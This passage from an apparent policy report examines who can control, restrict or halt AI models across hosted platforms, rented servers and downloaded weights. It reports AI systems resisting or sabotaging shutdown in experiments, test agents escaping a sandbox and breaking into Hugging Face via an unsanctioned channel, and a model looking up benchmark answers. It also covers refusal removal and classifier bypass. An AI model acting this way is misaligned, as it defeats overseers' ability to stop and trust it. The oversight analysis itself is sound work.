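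The shutdown affected everyone because Anthropic could not check nationality in real time. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes Fable as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The company's other models stayed available.

Outsiders cannot easily judge whether the order was justified. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), but the government did not publish it. Anthropic argued that the bypass exposed nothing special. In its tests, weaker models such as Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and even the small Claude Haiku 4.5 could write the same exploit. If so, the withdrawal did little to keep this ability from anyone. But Anthropic had an interest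 in reaching that conclusion, and officials may have worried more about what the next bypass would expose than about this one.

Over the next two weeks Anthropic worked with the government and trained a new classifier that blocks the technique from Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. That figure does not predict how well the classifier will handle new techniques. The classifier also flags more innocent requests during ordinary coding. On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter in which the Commerce Secretary told Anthropic that it no longer needed an export licence for the models. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own products on 1 July, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft were to get it back afterwards.

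Few other products with so many users could be withdrawn in an evening and returned three weeks later with a repair. But the control was coarse, and an American doctor in Boston lost access along with the people the order targeted. Knowing the users allowed finer control when Mythos 5 returned. Anthropic had approved each organisation individually, so the government could readmit some before the rest.

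A provider that had checked everyone's passport could have obeyed the order more precisely, but it would have had to collect identity documents from hundreds of millions of people, nearly all of whom posed no danger. Companies that rent out computing power face the same trade-off when checking their customers.

### What the provider cannot see

Suppose a customer asks a model for a program that tries common passwords on a website's login page. The customer might be a security team testing its own site or a criminal attacking someone else's. The provider's log contains the same request and program in both cases, because the program runs on the customer's machine.

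If an agent continues the task, the provider can also read the results that the harness sends back, but it depends on the customer's software to report them truthfully. A hostile operator could edit the results so that a stranger's server looks like the operator's own test machine. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that agents widen the existing information gaps between the firm that makes a model, the firm that builds a product on it and the firm that uses the product. In the login example, the firm best placed to refuse doesn't know the program's target, though the firm using the program does.

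Attackers can also divide a task so that no single request looks harmful. Thirty days of logs help if all the pieces pass through one provider, even under several accounts, but much less if the attacker gets one piece from Anthropic and another from OpenAI. The attacker can also give the openly harmful steps to a downloaded model that no provider monitors, and use the stronger commercial model only for difficult steps that look harmless.

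A provider that runs every part of a system and has its records can still find out late what the system did. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped from an internal test, and about 700 of them broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI was running both the models and the test. Perez recounts that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. The test used reduced safeguards, so it is weak evidence about how closely OpenAI watches its customers.

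### Power over users

At its release, Fable 5 was designed to give worse answers to some questions about building advanced AI, as *Behold Mythos!* reported, and it did not notify users when this happened. Researchers were furious. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, wrote that having access "rug pulled in an under the table fashion is appalling" (Fortune, 2026).

Lambert's complaint leads to a broader objection, that a company running the model can decide what its users may work on, store what they write and cut them off. Only a few companies offer models of this quality, so a user refused by one has few alternatives. Some of those users also compete with the company. Governments can also demand stored conversations, which is why Forrester warned that safety monitoring now sits close to "potential government visibility".

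Within days, Anthropic made the rerouting visible to users and admitted it had made the "wrong tradeoff", according to Tech Jack Solutions, which cited news reports. Users who know about a restriction can at least complain or use another service. But Anthropic kept the restriction, and Fable still diverts some requests about AI chip design and the infrastructure for training large models.

Competition has protected large companies, which got Anthropic to rewrite its storage rules within months, but a lone researcher has no such influence. Competition also has mixed effects on safety, since a chemist blocked by an overcautious classifier can switch providers, but so can a malware writer blocked by a sensible one.

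Public rules could limit the providers' discretion. Anthropic wants binding rules that apply equally to all developers of the most capable models, and is drafting a common scale of jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A scale written by the largest firms would leave them with much the same power, so most of the protection would have to come from law. But the June order shows that a government can also use central control arbitrarily. Perez notes that the order's legal basis remains undisclosed, and that existing rules on stopping AI systems barely cover how and when a system may return. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided it follows a transparent process set out in statute.

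The best argument for provider control is that someone must be able to correct very harmful mistakes, for example by withdrawing a model that turns out to help people build weapons. That justifies blocking requests for malware and pathogens, and keeping the ability to shut a model down. It is a much weaker justification for diverting questions about chip design, because that precaution also hinders Anthropic's competitors, and outsiders cannot tell which purpose it serves.

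## Agents on third-party hosts, where control is divided

Many agents run on machines that belong to neither their users nor the model's developer. A business might rent a ready-made agent service from Anthropic or Amazon, or a hobbyist might install an agent on a rented server. In both cases, several companies each control part of the agent and can stop only that part.

### Agent platforms

Claude Managed Agents is the hosted service in which Anthropic separated the harness from the sandbox. The customer chooses a model, writes instructions and selects tools, and Anthropic runs everything else. According to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026), logins for outside services stay in a vault until a proxy needs them, and a log kept outside the agent's process records every model call, tool call and result. Customers can read that log, interrupt the agent or delete a session,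 according to Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview*. Anthropic therefore controls the machine, the credentials and the logs, and it can halt the model and the harness together.

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore leaves more to the customer. AWS runs each user session in its own small virtual machine, called a microVM, which it destroys when the session ends. AWS secures and patches the layers below the microVM, and the customer is responsible for the agent's code and anything else that happens inside it. AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* warns that any code in the microVM can read the credentials that give the agent access to the customer's other AWS services. AWS can also manage logins for outside services, such as GitHub and the payment company Stripe, so that the agent's code doesn't have to contain them.

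Customers can put a gateway in front of an AgentCore agent to screen requests and control who may send them. The gateway protects the agent only if every request passes through it, which is also a requirement for a reference monitor. Meeting this requirement depends on the customer's settings, and AWS tells customers to block direct access to the agent.

AgentCore can also run agents on virtual machines in the customer's own AWS account. According to AWS's *Security model and permissions for Runtime Instances*, the customer can then inspect the machine and limit what AWS's agent service may do to it. But the customer's organisation-wide policies do not restrict the role AWS uses to delete and clean up resources, and AWS still runs the underlying hardware.

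Google's competing service gives the sandbox no standing credentials. Google Cloud's *Managed Agents API on Agent Platform sandbox environment* describes tokens that give access only to the folders or skills the customer has selected. This limits what a misbehaving agent can reach, but how much depends on the customer's selection.

### Tools on the customer's machines

Some companies want a managed agent but cannot let their files leave their network. Anthropic offers them self-hosted sandboxes, in which Claude and the harness run on Anthropic's infrastructure and the tools run on the customer's machines. Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes* describes the link as a queue. A worker program on the customer's side collects jobs from Anthropic, runs each command Claude requests and returns the result.

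The customer has root on the worker's machine and can block any command. Anthropic receives the results but cannot check what the machine did. Anthropic's *Security model* states that the company does not inspect the sandbox and cannot tell whether someone has tampered with it. Red Hat, which helps maintain OpenShell, notes that the customer must isolate the tools and protect credentials inside the sandbox, and suggests using OpenShell to do so.

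Stopping such an agent takes some care. If the customer revokes the worker's key, Anthropic rejects the worker's next request, but a command already running on the customer's machine can finish. If the customer switches off the worker, new jobs wait in Anthropic's queue and start when a worker reconnects, so the problem may return.

A "self-hosted" sandbox can also run on another company's computers. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* lists Cloudflare, Daytona, Modal and Vercel as possible hosts. If a bank used one of them, Anthropic would run the model, the hosting company would run the machine the tools run on, and the bank's own staff would set the permissions.

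### OpenClaw on a rented server

OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that people install themselves. eSecurity Planet's *OpenClaw’s Rapid Rise Exposes Thousands of AI Agents to the Public Internet* reported that it spread very quickly in late January 2026. Users usually connect it to their messaging and other accounts, and to a model that another company hosts.

On a rented virtual server, the agent's owner has root and the hosting company controls the hypervisor underneath. The credentials and logs are on the same disk as the agent. Cloud Security Alliance's *OpenClaw threat model* found login tokens and keys in unencrypted files. OpenClaw's *Secrets and storage* warns that any program or user with access to the files can read the agent's transcripts, and recommends separate system accounts or machines for stronger isolation. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, the design assumes one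 trusted operator and was not built to protect users of a shared agent from each other.

Many early users left the agent reachable from the public internet. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* found 21,639 exposed installations on 31 January 2026, though most required a token for access. Techzine reported that the security company SecurityScorecard later counted 40,214, with 45% of them on Alibaba's cloud. *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures*, from the security company Hunt.io, identified over 17,500 with a flaw that let strangers collect stored keys without logging in. Of the deployments it found, 98.6% were on cloud or hosting companies' machines. That share probably overstates how common rented servers are among OpenClaw users, because internet scans miss laptops behind home routers. Still, the scan shows that thousands of badly secured agents were running on these companies' machines.

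| Arrangement | Who has root | Who holds the credentials | Who holds the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Managed Agents, fully hosted | Anthropic | Anthropic, in a vault outside the sandbox | Anthropic; the customer can read and delete them |
| Claude Managed Agents, self-hosted sandbox | Anthropic for the harness, the customer for the tools | The customer, for anything stored in the sandbox | Anthropic for the session, the customer for activity on its machines |
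| AgentCore in a microVM | AWS beneath the microVM, the customer inside it | AWS issues them; code in the microVM can read them | AWS records who called the agent; the customer's account receives command logs |
| AgentCore in the customer's account | The customer, above AWS's hardware | AWS issues them; code on the machine can read them | The customer's account |
| OpenClaw on a rented server | The owner, above the hosting company's hypervisor | The owner, on the server's disk | The owner, on the same disk |

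### Six places to halt an agent

Perez identifies six places where someone can halt a running agent. The table gives the party that usually controls each.

| Place | Who usually controls it | What a halt there leaves |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Model provider | Instructions the model has already issued may still be carried out |
| The interfaces to tools and services | The person or firm deploying the agent | The agent may retry, or find another tool |
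| The server running the harness | The deployer or a cloud company | Someone can start the harness elsewhere |
| The servers running the model | Model provider | The harness keeps running, with tool calls already issued |
| The chips | Chip maker or regulator | Export controls govern who acquires chips, not what running chips do |
| The power supply | Utility or data centre | Effects on other systems remain, and the logs may be damaged |

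Sometimes a halt is controlled by a party other than the usual one. When a customer buys Claude through Amazon Bedrock, for example, Amazon rather than Anthropic can suspend the customer. None of the six halts undoes a finished action, such as a sent message or a changed database record.

A halt at these places does not require the agent's cooperation, which matters because agents do not always obey an instruction to stop. Perez cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues covering over 100,000 trials on 13 models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. Putting that instruction in the high-priority system message made most models more likely to resist.

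The trials were artificial, and Perez notes that resistance was much rarer, at about 16%, in a benchmark of more realistic situations. Resistance also has no effect unless the harness carries out the model's commands, and whoever controls the harness's server can stop the harness whatever the model outputs.

### One agent, several stops

Suppose a shopkeeper installs OpenClaw on a rented server to reorder stock, connects it to a hosted model and gives it the login to the shop's payment account. The agent misreads a spreadsheet and starts buying hundreds of coffee machines from several wholesalers. It has also written a short script that can run without the model, checking prices every hour and placing an order whenever they fall.

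Here is what each party can stop, and what continues:

- The model provider suspends the shopkeeper's account. The agent can make no new decisions, but the script goes on ordering. If the shopkeeper has also given the agent a key to another company's model, it may switch to that.
- The hosting company shuts down the server. This stops both the agent and the script. Orders already placed still ship, any subscriptions renew, and the payment login still works for anyone who has a copy.
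- The payment company blocks the account. The agent and the script keep running, and can still place orders with wholesalers who send an invoice later. Goods already paid for still arrive.
- A wholesaler cancels its orders and closes the shop's account. The agent can buy from another wholesaler.
- The data centre cuts the power. This has the same effect as shutting down the server, except that other customers on the same equipment lose service too.
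- The shopkeeper stops the agent, deletes the script, changes the payment login and asks the wholesalers for refunds. This is the most complete stop, but it starts only once the shopkeeper notices, and some wholesalers may refuse.

Blocking payments first limits the loss while somebody works out what happened. The hosting company should then pause the server and keep its disk, because the disk holds OpenClaw's transcript, which may be the only full list of what the agent bought.

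All this assumes that the shopkeeper is honest. If the operator is a fraudster with stolen card details, the most complete stop in the list won't happen, because the person able to carry it out doesn't want to. The fraudster can also get around the other stops by renting another server, opening a new model account and using another stolen card. To prevent that, the companies would have to recognise the same person in each other's records. The model provider has the prompts, the hosting company has the server's billing details, and the payment company has the charges, but they may not know which other companies are involved.

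Companies have cooperated on this kind of problem before. Perez describes how antivirus companies, domain registries and internet service providers worked together to contain Conficker, a computer worm that spread from November 2008. Participation was voluntary, and one participant recalled that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". There is time to assemble such a group when a worm spreads for months, but not when an agent is spending money on a Saturday night.

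### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

Perez studied what happens in practice using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms. Perez used 80 incidents to develop the questions, then had Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex independently classify the remaining 1,400. The models judged whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez settled disagreements under rules registered before resolving the full set, but after reviewing disagreements in a preview of 200 incidents.

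AI was central in the remaining 1,213 incidents. In 972 of them, or about 80%, nothing stopped the system. In the other 241, the system was stopped, mostly by regulators, courts or companies withdrawing their own products. Platforms and cloud providers stopped it in 34 cases, and automatic cut-offs inside the system did so in 32.

Perez looked at cases where a stop was possible but nobody had one available, and asked what was missing. Across all systems, it was usually legal authority (506 cases) rather than technical means (126). For agentic systems, which pursue a goal over several steps with little supervision, it was usually technical means. The table shows Perez's results by degree of autonomy. Some of the counts are calculated from published percentages and totals.

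| Type of system | Incidents | Stopped | Stop available but unused | Legal authority missing | Technical means missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-agentic | 883 | 155 | 190 | 467 | 71 |
| Assists a human decision | 210 | 48 | 103 | 34 | 25 |
| Agentic | 120 | 38 | 47 | 5 | 30 |

In 47 agentic incidents, somebody could have stopped the system and did not. Perez concludes that the capacity to stop agentic systems is often missing, but that was true of fewer incidents, the 35 in the last two columns. Only six of the 30 technical gaps involved software agents. The rest involved 15 vehicles, eight robots and one other system. A self-driving car that fails to detect a lorry needs better sensors, so we can learn little from that failure about how to halt an agent on a rented server.

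The 80% figure also has limitations. It includes harms that were over before anyone could have reacted, such as a fatal 2016 crash of a Tesla on Autopilot. A shopping centre withdrew its security robots days after one hit a child, but Perez did not count this as a stop because the harm was already done. The database also contains only reported incidents, and a company that quietly halts a faulty agent in time has little reason to report it.

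The classification is uncertain. The two models' labels matched on what had stopped the system in about 80% of the retained incidents, but on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.32 for feasibility, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. That is fairly low, although kappa tends to be lower when most cases fall into one category, as they do here. There is no agreement figure for whether the missing piece was legal or technical. Perez's rules also counted deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps, which raised the legal total.

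Agreement does not guarantee accuracy either, since two language models may misread a vague news report in the same way. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder incidents on which the models had agreed and changed the classification of five. The finding that most recorded harms were not interrupted probably holds, because Perez found the same when using only incidents on which the models agreed. The finding about agents rests on few cases and on the autonomy classification, the least reliable in the study.

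### The Hugging Face intrusion

The party that can stop an agent may not know that it needs stopping, as happened when OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Hugging Face's security team and its own AI agents shut the intruding agents out, but could not switch off those agents or the models behind them. OpenAI could have switched off both, but it did not yet know that the intruding agents were its own.

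Attributing the break-in, which happened over the weekend of 11 July, took days. In a public notice of 16 July, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Hugging Face described the model behind the attack as "still not known". OpenAI publicly named its own models on 21 July. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* counts from the weekend of the attack until OpenAI told Hugging Face, whereas Perez's four days end when OpenAI traced the intrusion.

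On 24 July, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that OpenAI had promised a technical report but given no date. OpenAI published the report on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack. Hugging Face also revised its own account. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* describes a detailed reconstruction on 27 July, later changes to the stated length of the attack, and a correction on 30 July about the role of third parties.

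The incident also led Perez to add a seventh place to halt agents. The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages through a channel they were not supposed to have. Cutting that channel would have left each agent running but made it harder for them to work together.

### Identifiers and channels for agents

If agents carried identification, a victim could find out sooner whom to contact. Chan and colleagues propose linking an agent to a person or company that can answer for it, much as a number plate links a car to its registered owner. Each running copy of an agent would have its own identifier, which could also carry other information, such as which safety checks the agent had passed. A trusted intermediary could keep the person's or company's name private and release it only when, say, a court needed it.

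They also propose agent channels, which separate agents' traffic on an existing service from everyone else's. In the coffee-machine example, a wholesaler could close its agent channel for an hour while people kept ordering through the website. The wholesaler could use the agent's identifier to find the shopkeeper, and perhaps the hosting company if the identifier listed it.

Both ideas work best with honest operators. An agent may be able to avoid a channel by using the ordinary website as a human customer would, and an operator with root can strip an identifier from the agent's messages. An identifier that the hosting company attaches to outgoing traffic would be harder to remove, because the operator of a rented server does not control the host's network, but a fraudster could choose a host that attaches none. Identifiers also do little until many websites and companies recognise them,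 so the first adopters bear the burden and get few of the benefits.

So far, the clearest examples of adoption are inside single platforms. AWS, for instance, records which account called an AgentCore agent and in which session. But if a company sends all its users' requests through one AWS account identity, the record identifies only the company, not the user. AgentCore also does not check that a session belongs to the user making the request, so one user could send a request into another user's session unless the company's own software checks.

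Identification of agents between companies is less developed. In 2025, Chan and colleagues found no equivalent of website logins for agents dealing with each other. Basic public information about agents was also scarce. Perez cites a review of 30 deployed agents in which developers had published nothing for 135 of 240 safety items, and almost nothing about how to stop the agents.

Stop commands also require identifying the sender. In one case Perez describes, a stranger changed their display name to that of an agent's owner and gave the agent instructions. The agent shut itself down, deleted its files and gave the stranger its administrator rights.

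## Edge devices and downloaded models

A hosting company can switch off a server that it rents out. When a model runs on hardware that its user bought, there is no such company, and the model may not need a network connection. Edge deployment covers both phones with built-in models and desktop computers running downloaded ones. A phone's maker usually keeps administrative control of the phone after selling it, so the maker is still the operator for the purpose of enforcing safeguards, whereas the owner of a desktop computer controls every layer.

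| Safeguard | Locked phone, maker's built-in model | Unlocked computer, open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | Holds, because the owner cannot edit the weights | Comes with the download, but the owner can train it away |
| Classifier | Holds, because the operating system runs it | Runs only if the owner installs it |
| Account suspension | Weak, because the local model can work offline | None |
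| Limits on actions | Hold, because the operating system confines every app | Hold against the agent if the owner sets them up, never against the owner |
| Logging | The maker sees little, because prompts stay on the phone | Whatever the owner decides to keep |
| Shutdown | The owner can stop it; the maker can disable features in an update | Only the owner can stop it |

### Locked devices

A locked phone enforces its maker's choices from the moment it starts. A small read-only program built into the chip checks the maker's digital signature on the next piece of software before running it. Each piece then checks the next, up to the operating system, which runs only apps with an approved signature. The owner has no root access, so they cannot replace the built-in model or remove the filter around it.

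Apps reach the built-in model only through the operating system. Apple (2025) opened the model behind Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, to other companies' apps through an interface called the Foundation Models framework. An app sends text and gets text back without loading the model. Google's Gemini Nano works similarly on Android, where the model is part of a system service that apps call.

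Apple does let developers modify the model a little with adapters, which are small files of extra parameters that tune the model for one task. A badly chosen adapter could weaken the model's refusals, so Apple's enterprise developer agreement of October 2025 defines an adapter as fine-tuning for a purpose that Apple permits. A clause reproduced in Law Insider's *Foundation Models Framework Clause Samples* also requires developers to maintain "reasonable guardrails" and keep their adapters compatible with the current model. An app with an outdated adapter may stop working with the current operating system, so each new model gives Apple a chance to retire old adapters.

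Running a model on the user's device protects privacy, but it also keeps the maker from seeing how people use the model. A provider like Anthropic can compare thousands of requests from one account, but someone could ask a phone's local model the same alarming question every day for a year without the maker finding out. The maker regains some visibility when a request is too hard for the phone and goes to a server. Some versions of Apple's third-generation models, which combine its own technology with Google's Gemini according to heise online's *Apple releases large cloud model for free to smaller developers*, run in the cloud, where Apple can apply the controls of a managed service. Apple's terms for Apple Intelligence include usage limits, age restrictions and enforcement.

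Recalling a model is also slower on a device than on a server. The legal position favours the maker. Apple, for example, licenses its headset's system software rather than selling it, and decides at its own discretion what later versions contain. But a new version protects nobody until the device installs it, and a phone that is left in a drawer or whose owner keeps postponing updates will keep running the old model.

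Even on a locked phone, an app can bring its own small open-weight model instead of calling the built-in one. The operating system still keeps that app away from other apps' files, but it doesn't check what the model writes, and the maker's main remedy is to remove the app from the store. Many Android phones also let their owners switch off the signature check at startup, and people sometimes find flaws that let them take over phones whose makers don't allow this.

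Controls on laptops are looser still. On a Mac, a command called "fm serve" makes Apple's model available to other programs on the machine. In the forum post *Is programmatic use of fm serve from a distributed macOS app permitted?*, a developer quotes Apple's notice that nobody may use its models programmatically "except as expressly permitted" and asks whether an ordinary app may use the command. The developer had to ask because the program would run whether or not Apple allowed it. The limit is contractual, and Apple can enforce it only against developers it notices.

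None of this has mattered much for serious misuse so far, because only small models fit on a phone. Someone planning a cyberattack would gain little by breaking Apple's lock when far more capable models are free to download.

### Unlocked computers

The Chinese company Moonshot AI offers the weights of *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, one of the strongest open models, on Hugging Face. The download page gives two commands for running the model with vLLM, a common model server. One installs vLLM and the other starts it with the model loaded, but neither starts a classifier.

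Some developers publish a filter alongside their weights. Meta, for example, has released a series of models called Llama Guard that check prompts and answers. Such a filter is useful to a company that wants to moderate its own chatbot, but it comes as a separate file. The main model works just as well without it, and the owner decides whether to use it.

Account suspension is impossible because the model needs no account, and a licence doesn't replace it. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reported that Moonshot attached a restrictive licence to the earlier Kimi K3. This gives Moonshot grounds to sue a company that openly breaks the terms, but no way to find a criminal who runs the model on their own hardware.

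If Moonshot learned that one of its models was unusually good at helping people attack hospitals, it could delete the files from Hugging Face and publish a safer version. But everyone who already had the old files could keep using and sharing them, because the weights are a list of numbers and nothing in them contacts Moonshot. If Moonshot had packaged them with a program that checked for permission at each start, the owner could remove that program or run the weights with another one. Forkast made the same point about Kimi K3, whose 1.4 terabytes of weights anyone can copy and run on machines with no outside connection. Moonshot therefore could not withdraw the model from everyone, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5 in an evening.

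Limits on actions work much better, provided the owner wants them. A container or a runtime such as OpenShell confines an agent whether its model runs nearby or in another country. The owner of a downloaded model has good reason to use one. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 escaped a test sandbox in August and looked up a benchmark's answers online. The owner can also log everything the agent does and shut it down when it misbehaves. As with a hosted model, none of these measures restrain the owner.

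So a developer who wants to restrain the owner of an unlocked computer has to do it before publishing, inside the weights.

### What a developer can build into the weights

Refusal training is the most common method. The developer shows the model many harmful requests, rewards it for declining, and publishes the result. The downloaded model still tends to refuse, so a casual user who asks for help with a poison will probably be turned down. But the owner of the copy can remove the refusals by training it further on examples of compliance, which takes far less work than building a model. Refusal training leaves the underlying knowledge in place and only teaches the model not to use it.

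Some owners try to remove a model's restrictions with a prompt instead of retraining it. In a scan of model servers open to the internet, SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* found at least 201 running standard "uncensored" prompts, which instruct the model to drop its restrictions. The true number is higher, because the scan could read only prompts that the servers exposed.

Refusal rates measured on the developer's own service can also mislead testers about how a downloaded model behaves, so they should test the downloaded copy. Anzen Research, a little-known auditing group, tested Kimi K3 on Moonshot's service with the provider's filter active, and again on another company's servers with no filter. The results differed markedly, but the difference can't all be attributed to the filter, because the model reasoned before answering only in the first setup.

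A second method is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that a retrained model has less to reveal. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered material relevant to biological weapons out of the training text, then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the rest. The models did as well on unrelated tasks as models trained on unfiltered text. They also resisted 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of the missing material, more than ten times what earlier defences had withstood. But the models could still use dangerous information if somebody put it in the prompt, so an owner who connects such a model to a search tool may undo part of the protection.

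The third approach is to make the weights themselves hard to retrain. During training, the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker who fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful examples, then adjusts the original so that the attack works less well. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues reported promising results in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). Later that year, Qi, Wei and colleagues found that modest changes to the attack could defeat this defence and a similar one (*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*). A developer can update a classifier on a server but cannot patch downloaded copies of a model, so this kind of defence has to hold against every method that any owner will try over the life of the file.

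### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried data removal on a model near the frontier. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on its own service in October 2026, is Kimi K3 with much more training, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot saw the model get steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as this extra training grew. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in a general collection of training text and to security exercises in the model's trial-and-error training. It removed both from the training of the version it meant to publish and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

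It then compared the models on an in-house test built from recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. Each model received the program, its source code and a short hint. To pass, it had to make the program run code chosen by the model, within three attempts and with the usual defences on.

| Model | Share of exploit tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
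| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released, without the security material | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro trained with the security material | 90.5% |

Leaving out the security material doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. The extra training had raised the score by 57 points over Kimi K3, so leaving that material out removed about a sixth of the gain. Most of the skill seems to have come from learning to program well. This may be why filtering did so much more in *Deep Ignorance*: a model is unlikely to work out how to culture a particular pathogen if its training data never covers it, but understanding how the Linux kernel manages memory is already much of what attacking it requires. Moonshot also started from a finished model, so filtering the extra training data could not remove what K3 had already learned.

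Moonshot defends the release by comparing K3.1 Pro with other models. It aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (quoted in *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model*, 2026), and it ranks K3.1 Pro below closed models released at least three months earlier. Moonshot adds that open models help organisations inspect old software that nobody else will check. That benefit is real, especially for a small hospital or utility that cannot send its code to a foreign company.

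The comparison with closed models is less convincing. Anthropic's Fable models may be better at hacking than K3.1 Pro, but an attacker has to get past their classifiers. The owner of a K3.1 Pro copy faces only refusals, which further training can remove. For most would-be attackers, an 81% model without classifiers could be more useful than a better one that blocks their requests. Moonshot's rule also lets the permitted level rise whenever a closed lab releases a stronger model, whether or not defenders have caught up.

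Even so, Moonshot is one of the few developers to have published a with-and-without comparison on a model of this size. The trimming would matter more if Moonshot's rivals did it too, since anyone who wants the last few points can download DeepSeek's model instead.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The lack of enforcement matters more the closer open models are to closed ones in ability. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured this gap in days by finding the first public closed model to score as high as each open model on an index of general ability. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi K3.1 Pro's level 64 days before Kimi's weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared.

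The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, at the level of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June. The US government had Fable 5 withdrawn three days later, and by 1 December anyone could download an American model with about the same general score.

Other estimates are similar. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks models can complete, and cited an average of four months from the research group Epoch AI. The gap seems wider for hacking. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) presents a joint test by British and American government institutes, which included a benchmark of whether models can turn a known flaw into a working attack. The Decoder covered the result in *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* and added that the British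 institute had earlier put open models four to seven months behind on cyber skills, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. The institute still warned of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

These gaps are roughly how long a provider's controls can delay attackers. If Anthropic blocks a dangerous use of its newest model, it probably keeps that ability from determined attackers for some months, and defenders can use that time to repair the flaws the model would expose. A four-month delay, for example, is useful if companies patch their software within three months.

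The three-month figure does not apply to an ordinary laptop. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters and needs several expensive servers. A model with eight billion parameters, compressed in the usual way, takes up about five gigabytes and runs on a good home computer, but it is much weaker. Most people who want to run the strongest open models will have to rent hardware from a cloud company, which will then control the machines the model runs on.

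### How many people run their own models

Nobody can count private copies of a model, but some owners accidentally make theirs visible. Ollama, a popular free program for running open models at home or in an office, normally answers only requests from the same computer. Changing one setting opens it to the internet, and it doesn't ask for a password.

SentinelLABS and Censys scanned for such servers over 293 days in 2025 and found 175,108 of them in 130 countries. Of these, 36% appeared in only one observation, while a core of about 23,000 produced most of the activity. The total probably counts some machines more than once, because the addresses of home internet connections change. It also leaves out everyone who kept Ollama's default setting, which may be most users. The scan therefore shows that self-hosting is common and spread across the world, but it can't measure how common it is.

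The most common models had 8 to 14 billion parameters, and most hosts used heavily compressed versions. About 48% of the hosts advertised tool calling, which SentinelLABS considers the most serious risk because such a system can run code and change files. That percentage probably overstates the danger, because the label doesn't indicate whether the model has a harness to carry out its calls.

A newer scan suggests that careless owners can lose control of their machines to strangers. KIberblick's *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (2026) reported that the security company Rapid7 found 7,675 open Ollama servers on 10 November 2026, with signs of outside access on 4,209 of them (54.8%). Strangers had loaded or created models on these servers, often with names that looked like markers for a later visit. Some markers dated from June, so the owners had apparently not checked their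 model lists for five months. On 55 servers, intruders had tried to access password files and similar secrets, though Rapid7 could not tell whether they succeeded.

SentinelLABS's figure of 175,108 adds up nearly ten months of sightings, while Rapid7's 7,675 comes from one day's scan, so the drop does not mean that owners have become more careful. Exposure of AI software in general is growing. *Companies are building with AI* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Censys found nearly 268,000 reachable systems running 44 AI products in July 2026, up from about 164,000 the previous October. That count includes tools that connect models to company data, as well as more than 54,000 control panels for OpenClaw.

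An open server gives criminals free computing power and lets them hide behind someone else's IP address. A model provider would suspend an account that sent thousands of phishing emails, but an open server has no account to suspend, and its owner may notice only a higher electricity bill. SentinelLABS could not classify the networks of 16% to 19% of the hosts, depending on the method. When a security team finds a server in someone's home, it may have no one to contact and no authority to disconnect the server.

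### The case for owner control

Owner control also protects people. A doctor who runs a model on the clinic's own computer can use patients' notes without sending them to anyone, so the doctor doesn't need to trust a provider's promise not to keep them. A provider's rules can change, as Anthropic's storage rules did in June 2026.

Local models also keep working when the network or the supplier fails. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model on their phone, without a signal. Armed forces run models on closed networks partly for the same reason. The withdrawal of Fable 5 would not have interrupted work at a business that relied on a downloaded model.

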